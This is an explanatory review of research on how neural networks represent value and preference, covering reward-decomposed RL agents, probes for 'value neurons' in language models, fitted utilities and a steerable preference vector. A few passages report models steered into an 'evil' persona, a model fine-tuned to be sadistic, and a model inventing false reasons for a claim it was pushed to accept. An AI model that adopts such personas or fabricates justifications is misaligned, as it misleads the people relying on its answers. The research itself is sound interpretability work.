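Carrying on has the higher parcel value by 3 points, but recharging has the higher battery value by 5, so the robot recharges. With a fuller battery, the battery value of carrying on might rise from −6 to −2. The total for carrying on would then be 6, and the robot would keep delivering, even though its parcel values had not changed.

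If somebody deleted the battery values, the robot would deliver parcels until its battery ran out, and an observer might say that the edit had removed a drive. But the robot has a unified value as well as the two separate ones, because a point lost on the battery cancels a point gained from parcels. The earlier agent also combined separate inputs, object type and distance, on one scale. In this robot, however, each part is a full estimate of future reward and could control the robot by itself. Finding several complete estimates like these in a trained network would therefore not rule out a common scale.

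### A value for every pellet

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars studied sums of this kind in 2003. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues introduced the deep-learning version in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) to make learning faster.

Their first test was a 10 × 10 grid with fruit at five of ten possible locations. The network had ten heads, one for each location, and a fixed final layer that added their outputs. The researchers trained this network with their method, HRA, which trained each head on the reward from its own location, and with ordinary deep Q-learning, which trained only the total. HRA did clearly better, although the two networks had the same structure.

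They then applied HRA to Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. Every pellet, fruit and ghost had its own value. The agent scored 25,304 points from the game's normal start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier learning method.

An early version of the agent got worse after reaching about 10,000 points. A pellet was worth 10 and touching a ghost carried a penalty of 1,000, so when only a few pellets remained, the ghost values far outweighed the pellet values and the agent had trouble finishing levels. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the combined values of everything that earns points to run from 0 to 1, and reducing the ghost penalty to 10. The early version was adding all the values on one scale and weighting ghosts too heavily, though somebody watching it might have concluded that fear of ghosts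 had switched off a separate drive to eat.

In a final experiment, the researchers added a head that recorded any sequence of moves that had completed a level safely. When the agent met the same level again, this head gave the recorded move a very high value. The agent reached 999,990 points, the maximum the game can display. The new head works like a switch, since the other values hardly matter while it is active, but its value is still added to theirs and dominates only because it is so large. An ablation that measured only behaviour could easily make the head look like a gate that shares no common scale with the other values.

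### When the parts misdescribe the whole

HRA trains each head as if the agent were going to pursue that head's reward alone from the next step onwards. For part c, with reward r_c, the target is

r_c + γ × (highest Q_c in the next state).

The agent actually takes the action with the highest total, so these estimates can be wrong about its future rewards. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy is generally not optimal. Two years later, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues showed in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* how badly this approach can fail.

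In the game Cliffworld, an HRA agent standing directly below a treasure kept walking into the wall beside it until the episode ended. Taking the treasure is worth 15 and ends the episode. Bumping into the wall delays the treasure by one step, which lowers its value to 0.99 × 15, or 14.85, but leaves time to fetch some gold among the cliffs. If the gold head estimates the gold's value at 9, bumping into the wall scores 23.85 and taking the treasure scores 15. Bumping into the wall scores higher at every step, so the agent never collects the treasure or the gold.

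The gold value in this example would pass a causal test, because without it the agent would take the treasure. But it is a misleading guide to where the agent will go. A researcher who found such a signal in an unfamiliar network might report a drive towards gold, even though the agent never fetches any.

Juozapaitis and colleagues corrected the method by changing one term. Their target for each part is

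r_c + γ × Q_c(next state, a⁺),

where a⁺ is the action with the highest total in the next state. They prove that, when the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action often enough, each part converges to the reward of that kind that the optimal policy will earn. The sum converges to the ordinary Q function for the whole reward. After enough training, the agent therefore has the same totals as one that learned a single Q function. If both choose by those totals in the same way, no behavioural test can tell them apart, including the log-odds test.

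The researchers explained decisions by subtracting one action's values from another's, part by part, to show what each part contributes to the choice. For the robot with a low battery, recharging gains 5 on the battery and loses 3 on parcels. When there are many parts, their method lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If an action gains 6, 3 and 1 on three parts and loses 5 on a fourth, the method lists only the gain of 6, because it outweighs the loss by itself.

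They tried this on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket. Its reward includes a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing, and shaping rewards, which are extra points that guide learning, such as points for being near the landing pad. The agent landed consistently, but the shaping rewards determined nearly all its choices, even close to the ground, where the risk of a crash should have mattered most. Decomposition also exposed a training error. Some parts of the reward that could only subtract points had large positive values, which nobody would have noticed in the total.

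In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found that decomposed values generally helped people identify an agent's priorities more than summaries of its behaviour did. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to actor-critic agents. In a PPO agent, though, the policy may not contain the same parts as the critic. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on three rewards did better on all three with separate value heads than with a single head. That is a good reason to split a critic, but little evidence of how the generator itself represents the rewards.

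### One network against four modules

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (*PNAS*, 2023) compares agents that have a separate module for each need with agents that pursue one combined measure of success. All the agents had to keep a set of bodily quantities near their targets. The modular agents explored without special encouragement, coped better when the environment changed, and continued to do well as the number of needs grew.

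A shorter paper from the same project, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022), describes a simple version of the design. Agents moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Each agent had an internal store of each resource, which ran down steadily and had a target level of 5. One agent was a single Q-network, and the other had four smaller Q-networks, or modules, with the same total number of weights. Each module saw all four stores but earned reward only for bringing its own store closer to the target. This second agent chose moves by adding up the modules' Q values, so it too compared its options on a common scale.

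The single network needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks with only 1 per cent random moves throughout. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one module's goal also provides exploration for the others, because a trip to find water also gives the food module experience of new places.

The modules learn like HRA's heads, so each one's estimates are correct only if it controls all later moves. This may have done little harm here because the discount factor was 0.5. A reward five steps away counts for 3 per cent of its value, compared with 95 per cent at Cliffworld's discount factor of 0.99.

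Halfway through training, the researchers fixed the fourth store at 20, far above its target. The modular agent kept the other three stores near their targets, while the single network let them drift and did not clearly recover. Part of the reason may be the reward formula. The single network's reward was the fall in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

where each d is a store's distance from its target. A module's reward was the fall in d² for its own store. If one store is 1 unit off and the others are on target, correcting it earns 1 in either design. With the fourth store stuck 15 units off, the same correction still earns the module 1, but it earns the single network √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. The single network had almost stopped receiving reward for the stores it could still control. Giving both agents the same total reward would make this a fairer test of modularity.

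These comparisons show that an agent can benefit from separate values when its designers build them in, but they don't test whether a single network would develop separate values by itself.

### Two objectives in one network

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that looked inside a single acting agent trained on several rewards or needs. The closest work is on reward models, which are language models that score answers to provide a reward for training chatbots. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. Some learned from judgments about helpfulness, some from judgments about harmlessness, and some from both. Every model outputs one score, so a common scale is part of the design.

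In each single-objective model, the researchers selected the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest average activation on that model's kind of data. About 50 per cent of the neurons in the combined helpful and harmless list appeared in both selections, compared with 30 per cent for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. The researchers then set groups of these neurons to zero in the models trained on both objectives.

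| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy on harmlessness tasks | Accuracy on helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.5% |
| Shared | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| Harmlessness only | 59.9% | 49.7% |
| Helpfulness only | 61.0% | 49.6% |

The shared neurons matter most, but removing them also removes more of the network. A 50 per cent overlap between two lists of equal length means that the shared group is twice as large as either of the other two.

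Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons have the same function for both objectives. They copied these neurons' activations from the helpful model into the mixed one, then did the same from the harmless model. They scored each comparison +1 if both edits changed performance in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, which is good evidence of conflict. On helpfulness tasks, the shared neurons averaged only −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons.

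They also argue that neurons for one objective suppress the other, because zeroing the harmlessness neurons in a harmless model improved its performance on some tasks that reward answering. General damage to the model could produce the same pattern. On one test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the edit raised how often the model preferred the helpful answer from 5.8 to 32.8 per cent. On the matching test of questions it should refuse, its accuracy fell from 98.7 to 71.2 per cent. Both figures moved towards 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

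Some reward models have separate objectives by design. One of these, ArmoRM, produces 19 scores and uses a gate to weight them according to the prompt. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested interpretability tools on this model. The tools can split a reward into contributions from each component of the network, but these contributions had almost no relationship with the effect of patching each component (average rank correlation −0.03). By default, the calculation for ArmoRM averages the directions of the 19 objectives and ignores the gate, but contributions also failed to match patching effects in a model with a single score, where the correlation was −0.26. A list of contributions is therefore a poor guide to which components matter, even when researchers know the design.

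### The missing experiment

Researchers could test their tools on three agents in the same game. One, trained with the corrected method, would add up separate values. Another would switch between drives, for instance by pursuing water whenever its water store was low and food otherwise. The third would be an ordinary network trained on the total reward. The switching agent is essential as an example of separate drives without a common scale, because HRA, the corrected version and the modular agents all add their values together.

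*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes a suitable environment for testing whether an agent has a value signal. A PPO agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it also has needs to explore, grasp objects and open doors. These needs grow over time, and the agent earns extra reward for lowering the sum of their squares. Opening a door reduces the need to open doors to zero, so the agent earns 0.81 when that need stands at 0.9 but only 0.09 when it stands at 0.3. The door's value therefore changes while its appearance stays the same, as the test requires. The agent would have to receive its current needs as an input.

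The researchers would look for a signal that represents the value of opening the door. They would then repeat the earlier common-scale test by raising that signal and checking whether the log-odds shift equally against every competing need. If they could correctly tell the adding agent from the switching one with these tools, we could have some confidence in their result for the ordinary network.

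The fruit-collecting networks are an easier place to start. The ordinary version has the same ten heads as HRA, but its training constrains only their sum. Adding 2 to every output of one head and subtracting 2 from every output of another would leave all the network's choices unchanged. If the heads still matched individual fruit locations, training on a single number would have produced separate values. If they didn't, the shared layer beneath them might still contain such a split, and researchers could use the HRA version to learn what to look for.

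## Probing language models for value and preference

Researchers have also looked for signals of value in language models, which face far more varied choices than networks trained to run mazes or collect fruit. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, or word-piece, in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems.

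Studies of language models use "value" to mean either expected success, which is the chance that the model will complete its current task, or preference, which is how much it favours one option over another. A model could be almost certain to copy out a list correctly and still choose to write a story instead. Expected success is roughly what a critic estimates, and a critic's estimates can conflict with the actor's choices, so finding such an estimate in a model is weak evidence of how it ranks its options.

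### Predicting success from a few activations

Xu and colleagues treated a language model solving a maths problem as a reinforcement-learning agent. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written, each new token is an action, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their discount factor is very close to 1, so the value of a state is nearly equal to the probability that the model will answer correctly.

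The probe is a small neural network that estimates the probability of success from the residual stream at one layer. It is trained by temporal-difference learning, which compares each estimate with the next one. If the probe puts the chance of success at 40 per cent after one token and 60 per cent after the next, the difference of 20 points is treated as an error, and training adjusts the probe to reduce it. After the final token, training compares the estimate with the actual reward.

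The researchers then ranked the coordinates of the residual stream (the individual numbers that make it up) by how heavily the probe weighted them, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted success about as well from less than 1 per cent of the coordinates as from all of them. Xu and colleagues call the remaining coordinates value neurons, by analogy with brain cells that respond to how much an animal values something.

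Before the model starts writing, these predictions are only moderately accurate. The measure is AUC, the chance that the probe scores a problem the model will solve higher than one it will get wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 0.67. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the value neurons on both sets. The early signal may therefore be largely an estimate of how hard the question is. By the end of a response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

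Xu and colleagues also looked for signals of a sudden change in the chance of success. In the brain, dopamine neurons respond to the gap between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had already reported a related kind of learning in Llama 3 70B. To measure these changes, Xu and colleagues had a model finish the same solution several times from the end of each paragraph. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed when started just before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed when started just after it, the paragraph has raised the chance of success by 0.5.

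They trained a second probe to predict these changes and called the coordinates it relied on dopamine neurons. In their examples, one such coordinate rises when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The overall relationship is weaker than these examples suggest, with an average rank correlation of 0.28 across the layers of one model. Even so, when the probe chose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step, three models averaged 72.3 per cent on MATH500, a set of maths problems, compared with 66.1 per cent when the choice was random.

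### What happens when the value neurons are gone

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model needs its value neurons by setting the top 1 per cent of them to zero in one layer at a time. The model normally solves 75.2 per cent of MATH500. The table compares the result with zeroing the same number of coordinates chosen at random, by a next-token probe, or by Wanda, a standard method for finding the important parts of a network.

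| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The value neurons clearly matter, but removing them does more damage than we would expect from losing an estimate of success. A PPO agent plays just as well without its critic. If a language model used such an estimate to decide when to check its work, it should become careless without the estimate but still be able to do maths. The fall to 1.2 per cent suggests that these neurons also carry something more basic.

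Xu and colleagues argue that the effect is specific to reasoning. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy on another set of maths problems from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent, but hardly changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall. However, general damage to the model could produce the same pattern, because a maths solution usually takes many sentences and an error in any of them can spoil the answer, while a factual answer may need only a name.

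The researchers acknowledge two confounds. Probes trained on different samples of the model's answers may select different coordinates, and some of those selected may also have unusually large activations. Zeroing a coordinate with a very large activation changes the residual stream far more than zeroing a typical one. The researchers tested several methods of finding such influential coordinates in layer 2. Zeroing the most harmful set lowered MATH500 accuracy to 65.8 per cent, while zeroing the value neurons lowered it to 37.0 per cent. This is good evidence against the second confound in layer 2, but they report no such controls for layer 5, where the damage was greatest.

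The probe tends to select the same coordinates whichever questions it is trained on. Across three sets of questions, the selected coordinates overlapped much more than expected by chance, and the overlap rose sharply as the selection narrowed to the most important ones. One possible explanation is that the model stores a general estimate of success in a fixed set of coordinates. The overlap could also arise if the probe tends to select coordinates with large activations, since these may be much the same for every question.

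### Confidence and preference can separate

A more informative experiment changes an estimate of success without destroying the model's abilities. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B. It used 300 artificial conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a secret rule, such as "include a dash", receives +1 or −1 after each attempt, and eventually discovers the rule. In the first paragraph after the discovery, success is assured as soon as the dash appears. The value axis is the direction found by subtracting Qwen's average activations on the text before that point from its average activations on the text after it.

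On competition maths problems, the model's position along this axis was lower in solutions where it changed its mind, and dropped just before words like "Wait". Steering the model towards high value made it change its mind less often and predict more often that its answer would be correct. It also made the model less likely to say "yes" when asked whether its answer would be *incorrect*, so the steering doesn't simply make it agreeable. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. The model therefore seems to use something like an estimate of success to decide whether to continue with its current approach.

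This estimate did not control which option the model preferred. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word from a list, with a method that makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The copies picked the word 88 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent. In the ten copies the researchers examined more closely, the preferred word more often had the highest position on the value axis when it appeared in the model's own answer. Its position hardly changed when it was only an option in the user's question. When the researchers steered that option towards high value in the original model, the model did not choose it more often.

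A second direction did respond to the preferred word in the question. Jiang and colleagues built it by comparing the first paragraph after the discovery with the paragraph in which the model made the discovery, before any positive feedback. When they steered an option along this direction, the model chose it 44.1 per cent of the time, up from 37.7 per cent. They suggest that the second direction represents how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn approval, while the value axis represents the model's confidence in what it is doing. The effect is modest and comes from ten words, but it shows that the two quantities called value can have separate directions in one network.

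### Turning choices into utilities

To look for preferences inside a language model, researchers first need to measure them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". They then reversed the order, asked again, and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

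They then gave each outcome a utility that varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the parrot has a mean utility of 1 and a free umbrella has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time. If both variances are 2, the same difference in mean utility gives only 69 per cent. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best match all the observed choices.

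The method produces utilities for any set of answers, so Mazeika and colleagues use the quality of the fit to judge whether a model's preferences are coherent. A good fit is informative because the method has only two numbers per outcome with which to match preferences across 124,750 possible pairs. The fit improved as models got larger. Circular preferences also became rarer, falling below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas coin flips would produce them in a quarter of triples. The researchers conclude that large language models have coherent value systems.

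This conclusion calls for caution, partly because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't indicate that it has no preference or can't compare the options. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have such gaps in its preferences, but the forced choice hides them. Combining the two orders causes another problem. If a model always answers "A", each outcome wins half the time, so the method treats the model as indifferent even though its answers follow a rule unrelated to the outcomes. Gilg and colleagues also cite a warning by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) that question format strongly affects what such studies measure.

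Even perfectly consistent answers would not show how the network reaches them, since either a single value or a strict order of priority among several drives would produce them. A model's stated preferences may also differ from what it does when it has a real choice.

### A direction that predicts and changes choices

Gilg and colleagues dealt with the last of these problems by letting the model do the task it picked. They offered two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, stories, coding and harmful requests. They fitted a utility for each task and trained a linear probe to predict it from the model's activations at the end of the task description, using 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. They call the direction the probe learned the "preference vector".

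| Correlation between predicted and fitted utility | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| New tasks on a topic left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |

The probe could have predicted the utilities by detecting what a task is about, since some topics are more popular than others. A control probe, trained on the output of a separate model that only summarizes the content of a text, predicted them less well, and the gap was wider for topics left out of training.

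They then changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. In one test they gave Gemma an "evil" persona, a prompt telling it to play a character who enjoys cruelty. They paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless task on the same topic and measured the probe's score at the end of a prewritten response. Without the persona, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. With it, they scored 1.15 points higher. The text-summary probe's scores also changed with the persona, but harmful tasks still scored lower. The gap shrank without reversing in Qwen at both positions, and in Gemma when the score was measured at the end of the request.

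More ordinary changes gave stronger results. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, the change in the probe's score for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose them. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence character description so that the character either loved or disliked a particular subject. Out of 50 tasks, the one on that subject showed the biggest difference in score in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. The vector therefore does well at tracking changes in evaluation, which researchers never tested for the channels in the maze network.

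The preference vector also affects Gemma's choices. The researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At the strongest setting they report, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent when they reversed the signs. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Editing the activations for only one task worked less well, particularly when both tasks were harmless. Lowering a harmless task's score reliably turned Gemma away from it, but raising the score helped only slightly, perhaps because it was already near the top of the scale.

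The same method failed in Qwen. At the best layer, steering moved the choice by 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, although the probe predicted more accurately in Qwen. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks, and other research suggests that adding a single direction works poorly in such models. Still, the evidence that the vector influences choice comes from only one model.

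A further experiment suggests that, by the time Gemma starts to answer, it has stored its choice partly as an instruction to pick whatever is in a particular position. The researchers ran the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations from the end of that prompt into the original run. This made Gemma switch to the other task in about 84 per cent of cases. When they copied the activations into a prompt with two unrelated tasks, about 31 per cent of the choices still switched. The late channels in the maze network were similar, in that they represented "up" or "right" and no longer "cheese".

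### The same direction under different personas

The evil persona shows that the preference vector can respond to more than the default assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues tested this further by giving Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a contrarian and a slacker, and measuring each one's preferences separately. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, it should predict another persona's preferences no better than the assistant's own preferences do.

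The assistant probe's predictions beat that standard for all six of the other personas. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, but the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.243. The researchers also trained a probe on each of the other personas and tested every probe on the personas it wasn't trained on. All 42 combinations beat the same standard. Steering with the assistant's vector moved the choice rate from about 5 to 95 per cent on average across the personas.

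The transfer is only partial. A probe's predictions for a new persona correlated more with the preferences of the persona it was trained on (0.67 on average) than with those of the new persona (0.43). With 2,000 training tasks in total, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation for an unseen persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

Transfer almost disappeared in one test where the persona came from further training instead of a prompt. After Qwen was trained to be sadistic, the assistant's probe predicted its preferences with a correlation of −0.10, and the reverse test gave +0.05. In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, probes did transfer to characters that other researchers had created by further training, so changing the weights doesn't always prevent transfer.

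Gilg and colleagues found no clear set of preferences common to all the personas they studied. Some people suspect that a language model has one underlying set of preferences and that its personas are masks. If so, when a probe is trained on one persona and tested on another, its errors might lean towards those underlying preferences, most obviously the default assistant's. Gilg and colleagues removed the part of the predictions that the two personas' own preferences could explain. The remainder resembled the mathematician slightly more than the assistant, and two other personas about as much.

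The same direction can therefore correspond to different preferences, depending on which persona the model is playing. When the researchers steered Gemma along the preference vector during open-ended conversation, the evil persona became more evil, while the assistant's rating for evil stayed at the bottom of the scale. This result is compatible with a single scale whose weights change with the situation, but a model's score for a task under one prompt may be a poor guide to what it will favour under another.

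### Value or approval

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, although the researchers trained it only on choices between tasks. When a prompt told Gemma to be a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher. A measure of task preference has no obvious reason to track truth, so the vector may represent something broader, such as whether an answer suits the role the model is playing.

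Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap by another method. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and looked for the direction along which its activations varied most. In layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation, and positions along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's answers. Steering along this direction also made the model judge news headlines as more positive.

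Lu and colleagues compared this direction with two others, one from judging whether words are positive or negative and one from judging whether claims like "'a' comes before 'b'" are right. The activations' positions along the original direction correlated at 0.964 with their positions along the word direction and at 0.995 with their positions along the claim direction. The researchers therefore named the original direction the Valence-Assent Axis, where valence means good or bad and assent means agreement. They found similar axes in seven other models.

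The directions may be less alike than the figure of 0.995 makes them seem. The model accepts some claims about the alphabet and rejects others. Any two directions that cleanly separate these two groups will give highly correlated positions, even if the angle between them is fairly large. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the directions aren't identical.

The steering experiments give better evidence that judgments of value and truth share a mechanism. When pushed towards agreeing with a false claim, the model often invented a reason for it. For instance, it justified the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by writing that "i" comes before "h". In smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than the facts. It therefore seems to track what the model endorses, whether or not that is true.

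Lu and colleagues interpret the axis as a signal of assent, and one of their experiments supports this interpretation over the view that the axis measures value. They asked the model to choose between two words with no other context. Steering made it choose words like "correct" over words like "incorrect" but had no effect on choices between words like "apple" and "banana". They added the vector to the whole prompt, so if the axis measured how much the model valued each word, steering should raise both words' scores equally and change neither kind of choice. A general signal of assent would explain why the model picked the approving word.

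Gilg and colleagues pushed the two tasks in opposite directions, so their steering results are better evidence that a model compares options. Their vector also seems to reflect more than whether a task is acceptable. When they left out a source of mainly harmful requests, which made up a tenth of the training tasks, the vector's direction barely changed (cosine similarity 0.959, where 1 means identical), so it must depend largely on differences among the other tasks.

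Asking the model which of two tasks it would rather *avoid* could help to separate a signal for preference from a signal for the answer it is about to endorse. The preference signal should still be higher for the task the model likes, while the endorsement signal should be higher for the task it dislikes. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar check on confidence by reversing their question about whether an answer was correct. Gilg and colleagues don't report such a check for the preference vector.

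### Where the direction comes from

A language model could acquire a value-like direction from pretraining, without reinforcement learning. People often write about what is good, true, likely to work or worth choosing, so representing these things would probably help a network predict their text. Lu and colleagues suspect that their axis comes from pretraining, although they tested only models that had been trained further.

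In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several language models in a maze designed to have no emotional associations. They then extracted one direction from rewarded paths and another from punished paths, and the two were nearly opposite. Steering with the punishment direction on unrelated tasks made the models describe themselves more negatively, express uncertainty and keep changing their minds. The researchers interpret these directions as a signal of how well or badly things are going for the model's goals.

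Steering with these directions had the same effects in models that had never trained in the maze, so reinforcement learning had used a direction that already existed. The effects also largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with training on examples. Xu and colleagues found something similar when they compared a base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. When they narrowed the selection to 1 per cent of coordinates, each trained version shared about 44 per cent of its value neurons with the base model, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance.

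Later training can still change what such a direction responds to. Jiang and colleagues measured Qwen's position on their value axis just before it answered 57,432 prompts from a public chatbot site. Of the quarter of prompts with the highest values, 33 per cent asked the model to extract information from a text, compared with none in the lowest quarter. The base model showed no such pattern.

It is therefore harder to tell what a single reward produces from language models than from the maze and CoinRun agents, whose networks learned from reward alone. A language model may compare tasks on one scale because it learned to do so from human writing, and reinforcement learning may only have changed which tasks score highly.

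### A scale that the method supplies

Gilg and colleagues reduced each model's choices to one utility per task before they looked inside the model. Their linear probe had to output one number per task, so its success can't show that the model itself uses only one. The model may contain several separate signals that only the probe adds together.

Suppose a model has one signal for harm and another for mathematical content. It always avoids the harmful task, and considers mathematics only if the tasks are equally harmful. It would rank four tasks like this:

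| Task | Harm | Maths | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless maths problem | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless story | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful maths problem | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful story | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula 2 + maths − 2 × harm gives all four utilities exactly, so a linear probe could predict them perfectly even though the model never adds the two signals. Steering along the probe's direction would also work, because it makes a task look less harmful and more mathematical, and both of the model's rules favour that.

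Editing the signals one at a time would show whether the model weighs harm and mathematics on a common scale or gives avoiding harm strict priority. With a common scale, a large enough increase in the mathematics signal would make it choose the harmful maths problem over the harmless story, whereas no increase would be enough under strict priority. Researchers could also fit a choice model with priorities or switches to the original choices and check whether it predicts new ones better than a single utility does.

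Some existing results favour a common scale. The preference vector works on topics absent from its training, which would be hard for a probe that had only learned a list of popular topics. It also follows the model's choices when two preferences conflict. For example, a prompt may say that the model loves cheese but finds maths tedious, and then set a maths problem about cheese. However, the probe might still be adding signals that the model combines in some other way.

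Another result is hard to reconcile with a single scale that passes through the preference vector. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice as before in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. A new probe trained on what was left could still predict utilities for familiar kinds of task but did badly on new topics. Gemma can therefore apparently choose without the one direction they found that works across topics. The model may hold another copy of the same scale in a form that a linear probe misses, or it may choose by combining many narrower signals.
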